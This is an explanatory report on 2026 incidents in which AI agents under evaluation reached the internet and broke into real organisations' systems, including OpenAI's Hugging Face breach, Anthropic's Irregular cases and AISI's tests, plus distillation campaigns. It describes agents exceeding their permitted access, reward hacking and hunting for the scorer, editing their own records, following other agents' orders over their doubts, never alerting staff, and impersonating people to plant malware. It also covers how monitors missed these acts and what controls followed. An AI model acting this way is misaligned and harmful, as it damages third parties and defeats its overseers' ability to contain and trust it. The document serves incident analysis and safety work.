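Some of the later accounts corrected the earlier ones. OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release", and a week later as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to the July 21 statement, agents moved through OpenAI's research environment until they found a machine with internet access, but the August report describes them going out through Artifactory itself. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent" because its investigators could see the attacker's actions but not how many separate runs had produced them. METR had the transcripts and counted about 700 runs.

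The biggest change was to the starting date. In July, the incident looked like a test that had gone wrong within days, but by the end of August OpenAI had traced the message board to May and the first unauthorised file to April.

Some of these facts are better supported than others. The evidence linking OpenAI to the break-in is very strong because two companies found the link in separate records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. JFrog independently confirms the flaws in its product.

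Hugging Face is the source for the number of actions, the five datasets and the finding that its public models were untouched. The public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the events of May and June, the path through Artifactory, the 41 workers and the four repositories. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, so this check was not independent of OpenAI.

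METR and Redwood Research are the most independent source, but OpenAI limited the period they could examine to June 26 through July 13, and they relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical details of the attack. Nearly all the transcripts they saw date from July 7 or later, but one from June 26 shows an agent discovering an earlier message board, which supports OpenAI's account of June.

Their own figures are estimates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made errors that the researchers sometimes caught late. The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the researchers. Some of the attacking agents had also tampered with small parts of their own records.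 The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Judgements about what the agents were doing at a given hour are less certain.

In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents appeared to be looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event. Its report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face token that day to look for a file, but doesn't mention a second account or any probing of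 the servers.

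## Why the agents did it, why detection was late and what OpenAI changed

The agents were told to exploit one specified weakness in one piece of software, but about 700 of them attacked another company. OpenAI attributes this to a combination of unsolvable tasks, models trained to keep going for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. It also found that training had rewarded milder forms of the same behaviour.

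### Tasks without a solution

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. That would include 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47%, but only 7 of the other 700, or 1%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. (The ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks they discussed. Rounding in the 93% figure means it could be anywhere from 44 to 51.)

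This is good evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck. It doesn't show how many of the tasks were impossible, because very hard tasks would produce the same pattern. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible by the intended route, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of these tasks by getting the flag another way, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

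Thousands of agents probably had unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 used the main board, so being stuck does not fully explain why they used it. Part of the difference was how long agents could work. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

### What training had rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. That behaviour can include reward hacking, in which the model gets the score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

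OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the research model's training records. One agent had to recreate a software library it couldn't see, using a tool that let it compare its version's outputs with the original's. It exploited a flaw in the tool to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent asking itself whether this was allowed and concluding, "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that offered no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and used them to change the time.

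Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents also learned to communicate where they weren't supposed to. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks without the tool. Typically, one agent left itself a note in a shared service, and another found it and realised that other agents were there. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the run, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

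The research model was also in training while the first message board and the route to the internet through Artifactory were open. Agents that looked for a new board on July 8 may have been repeating something that had worked for them before.

This account is plausible and fits the timing, but OpenAI hasn't tested it by training a comparable model without those rewards. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". METR and Redwood Research couldn't check it because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

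OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. The damage was unusually large, but the agents' behaviour was not unusual. The first agent to attack Artifactory in May was trying to fill in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

### Instructions from other agents

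On the board, agents began to take on one another's goals. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

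METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, without looking for one.

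### Answers or the scorer

METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The early explanation was that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. Platformer wrote in July, in *A big week for AI denialism*, that they had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark", and OpenAI still said in its August report that they were looking for solutions online.

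Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI had not implemented the second check described in the published ExploitGym paper, which tests whether the agent got the flag through the intended weakness. But the agents had read the paper and didn't know the check was missing, so they spent days looking for a way to make a calculated flag look as if they had got it through that weakness. They hoped to find records of earlier runs on Hugging Face, or even the scorer's code.

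METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts, in a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
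| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and for about 30 it was solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't check these classifications closely and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI now gives both motives in a post that accompanied its report. METR's ranking seems right, because an agent that already has the flag and believes its task is impossible has little use for a solution.

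Keeping answers off the internet would not have removed the main motive. If OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it scored them, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would probably have submitted calculated flags, and OpenAI would have recorded false passes. It would be better to give agents credit for reporting that a task is broken, and OpenAI says it is expanding training that does this.

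### How METR and Redwood worked

The finding about motive depends on which transcripts the three researchers saw and how they read them. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. To test the coverage of this set, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

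The reading is less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which could make the agents' reasons look better than they were. The researchers also couldn't run the research model themselves, so they couldn't test whether, for example, a clearer description of the scorer would have changed its behaviour.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the researchers' private report to the company had over 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging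 companies from inviting outside investigators. That concern is more likely to have softened the report's tone than to have changed its counts.

### Warnings from May to July

The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's detection and repairs, so the only public account of them is the company's own. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not describe any response at the time.

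On June 27, the day after agents became administrators of Artifactory, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. This was the clearest missed chance, because staff had correctly identified what was happening.

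Responders found the administrator-level break-in on July 5, after the proxy crashed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But other staff had identified the board eight days earlier, so the information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume testing.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, more than eleven days after agents had regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. It flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials during the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

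Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents broke into OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. Responders made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20.

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on June 27.

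### The repairs

OpenAI's most direct fix was to remove Artifactory from the research containers. Agents still need some packages and web pages, so those doing high-risk work can now reach only a service that holds stored copies of them. The same problem could return if agents find a way to write to that service.

Besides virtual machines, OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network limits for high-risk code, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so if an agent defeats one, the other should still contain it. Given what happened in July, these layers will help only if they also cover shared services. OpenAI says they prohibit both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work.

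OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27 by making a pause the default. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run by mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

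One preliminary finding suggests that customers face much less risk than these tests imply. OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the models run with the software and standing instructions used in its products. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and its report attributes that setup to ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.

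Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough at this scale. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and one agent that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

### The September escape and pause

On September 20, a research model in training got out of its sandbox again. It had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, without live internet access. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. It then reached the chatbot through DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, because a misconfigured server passed its lookups to the outside. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent tested the connection with a question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. BeyondTrust had exploited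 the same kind of DNS gap in Amazon's sandbox.

OpenAI's safety case, its evidence-based argument that the run was safe, was based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet. The monitor flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

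Detection was far faster than in July, but stopping the agent still took hours. The monitoring was less reliable than this case suggests. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS, and the monitor had rated some of those cases too low. In some cases, the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, so reviewers assumed the attempt had failed.

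OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It added two independent blocks on this route and limited DNS lookups to approved sites. It had described two independent network layers in August, so either those layers did not yet cover this environment or both had the same gap.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack copies of its research systems. It had kept a few outside connections for functions such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost every connection that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to signal to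 one another through a processor's cache.

These results suggest that virtual machines alone are not a complete safeguard. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed flaws the agents had found and resumed training on October 1. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

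### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out how the company now decides whether a model can move forward. Frontier models train inside sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters cut off from the internet, and they practise browsing on stored web pages. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

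A model must pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for practical work, and another before it is released to customers. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of how the model will behave. Once a model has wider access, its training and the controls in the product matter more. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

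The rules correct a central mistake of July, when OpenAI relied on a sandbox with little effective monitoring behind it. But the monitoring works best when models write down what they intend to do, as the July agents generally did, often very openly. OpenAI says it now tests whether its models remain this easy to monitor, during training and before deployment.

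## Other incidents reported by AI developers and evaluators

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 led Anthropic to search its records for agents that had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. The search began on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

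All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing company. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left access open. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity filters.

### Anthropic's four incidents

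| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it treated the target | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's user database | As real, but part of the exercise | July 24, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and one security vendor's database | As a simulation | July 24, 2026 |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's online application | As a simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped | July 24, 2026 |
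| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A third party's machine and one person's personal information | As part of the exercise | August 2026 |

The first three incidents date from April or later, so the longest delay among them was about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

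Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one it was meant to target. After failing to find the data on its intended target, it looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found the real company's website. It downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted a user's account. Anthropic later replayed that run up to various points and questioned the model. 89% of its answers acknowledged that the company was real, and 75% included a claim that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, every answer acknowledged that it had none.

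Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it expected the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors, which test new packages in isolation. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database.

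The research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and then broke into a company's application, but stopped when it recognised the company's name.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to end the task with a command provided for that purpose, but this failed, as did seven later attempts to give up. It then broke into a stranger's machine, and it considered the possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

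### What the audits counted

The July audit covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found break-ins in six of them, with an AI agent doing much of the searching. The audit missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, which it had engaged to investigate independently.

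Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included reinforcement learning tasks, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts), so one run can account for several transcripts. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

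Claude found all four again, which is reassuring, but it may share some blind spots with the models it was reviewing. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

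Break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This isn't an escape rate, because Anthropic chose runs where internet access was possible, and most of them may have had no open route. Anthropic has not published how many had one. If 1,000 did, the break-in rate among them would be 0.6%, and if only 100 did, it would be 6%.

The six runs also don't include every agent that went outside its limits, since an agent that reached the internet and did no harm there would not be among them. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four independent events. Dividing the six runs by the 481 million transcripts makes even less sense, because many of those transcripts come from tasks in which a break-in was never likely.

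### Irregular and its other customers

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. This is a separate case from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own sandboxes. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* appears to confuse the two when it lists Hugging Face first among the incidents connected to Irregular.

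Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. Willison quotes Meta as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. Meta has published much less than Anthropic, and its statement doesn't show whether the model had any sign that its target was real.

Irregular said that the incidents did not involve a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. There was no escape if the term means breaking the isolation software, since the agents used a connection that was already open. This report uses a broader definition, under which the incidents were escapes because the tests were supposed to be offline. The Record finds the denial of a sophisticated action hard to reconcile with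 Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to publish its package.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one evaluation scenario. Irregular's staff had checked that the name of the scenario's fictional company was not in use, but missed a little-known domain. Models from several customers attacked that domain, which had weak security. Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.7 had come across accounts in the company's system with names like "ctf", probably left by other AI agents.

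This explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases well, but not everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge in the same test environment. The PyPI upload did not involve a name clash. All four incidents involved the open connection, and Anthropic and Irregular give compatible accounts of it. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans to write down each test's setup and agree on it with the customer.

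Irregular also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. This figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because Irregular doesn't say how many of those simulations had an open connection or a target that the agent couldn't reach.

In August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other customers were affected. Google was also affected, and confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. According to Willison, Google had known since July and chose not to disclose it because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. If so, Gemini behaved better than most of the Claude models did, but this account is Google's own and came out only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

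The evidence here is too thin to describe the incident reported for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

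In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the task. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. Another person ran the code in an isolated environment to examine it, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

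Agents in separate runs also helped one another, as they had at OpenAI. One left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens another agent had left behind. AISI noticed none of this until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

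AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also argues for distinguishing out-of-scope behaviour from sandbox escapes. The distinction affects the remedy, because AISI had to reconsider the access it had chosen to give rather than close a gap. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

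AISI's numbers are much closer to a rate than Anthropic's because every AISI run had an open connection. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

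### Lesser cases and late discoveries

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases the company considers much less serious. In most, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For example, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran commands there to finish its calculations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes two cases in which Mythos 5 reached public data that normally costs money, one during a researcher's everyday work. Two sources told The New York Times that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

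The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

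The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police in the week of October 9, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* in The Business Times. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

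The tip predates both of Anthropic's audits, but neither audit led to its disclosure. Anthropic had said only that the larger audit found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins, so the two statements don't conflict. They show how much the number of reported incidents depends on what a company counts. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports, citing Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents. That total includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to make the models misbehave.

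Outsiders found some cases before the developer reported them. Willison describes reports by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis and attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

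### Faulty setups or models that press on

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to think that everything they found was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this assessment, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

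The setups were at fault. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been offline as intended. Several of the models also had a task they could neither finish nor leave. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 mainly lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to do. It engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of replays, and adding a note that access was prohibited reduced this to zero.

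Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain this way. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, in about 1% of its steps, the model clearly said that the systems were real. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It gave up the original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

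One weakness of replays is that the model is continuing a run that has already gone wrong and may just be following its own example. Anthropic found an effect of this sort. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule that the model had from the beginning might work better than one inserted partway through. Still, an agent that often disregards an instruction three turns later is poorly suited to a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

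The replays also weakened the July report's most hopeful finding, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that the original outcome may have been lucky.

AISI's test helps compare the two readings because nobody had left its connection open by mistake, and Mythos 5 still attacked real people's projects far more often than the other models did. The test had its own faults, including the misleading prompts and the lack of any rule about what agents could do online. Out-Law notes that AISI lists the missing rule and the disabled filters among the possible causes. But these conditions also applied to the other models, and most of them did nothing comparable.

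Training probably accounts for part of the difference. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now says leaving them out was a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

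Anthropic's later models still misbehave, but less often. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce. The models that misbehaved also said that the situation was fake in some way, which was true this time because the exercises were simulated.

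The setup let the agents reach real systems, and the models' behaviour explains why some of them kept going. The importance of each factor varies by case. The Opus 4.6 incident seems mostly due to a bad setup, since the model tried to quit eight times. Setup does not seem to be the main cause of the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 had identified the harm before it went ahead.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside evaluators. By default, they should run cyber tests with no internet access and verify this before every evaluation, and they should check that each task can be solved. A monitor has to watch each run and end it if the agent goes out of scope. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. In Irregular's tests, a false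 description gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

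## What AI companies have reported about distillation campaigns

Most of the public evidence on distillation campaigns comes from the companies whose models the alleged distillers used, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So far, there have been no matching records from a second party to confirm these companies' accounts. For the July break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records, and the two sets matched.

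### Three disclosures in February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US labs' work and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI's internal review suggested accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a passage saying that Chinese developers had once mainly collected models' written reasoning, but now also generated synthetic data, cleaned it in bulk and used it for a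 form of reinforcement training.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time.

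Google blamed private firms and researchers around the world but named no company. It said it had seen no direct attacks on its models from the state hacking groups it tracks. Fox News reported that Google had also blamed "state-aligned actors", which doesn't match Google's text.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

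| Lab | Exchanges | Share | What it sought from Claude | Stated basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe rewrites | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
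| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

DeepSeek's requests were few but specialised. Some asked Claude to grade answers against criteria, which produces scores that can be used to train another model through reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship.

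Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over 30 days, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts each of the three labs used, so MiniMax's accounts may have averaged many more exchanges.

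### Seven labs by September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" covers all 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
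| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | No figure | — | — |
| MiniMax | No figure | — | — |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for about 80% of them. Distillation probably grew, but Anthropic also got better at detecting it and connecting it to a firm, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from each.

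The number of exchanges is also a poor way to compare labs, because labs used their exchanges differently. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, while Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

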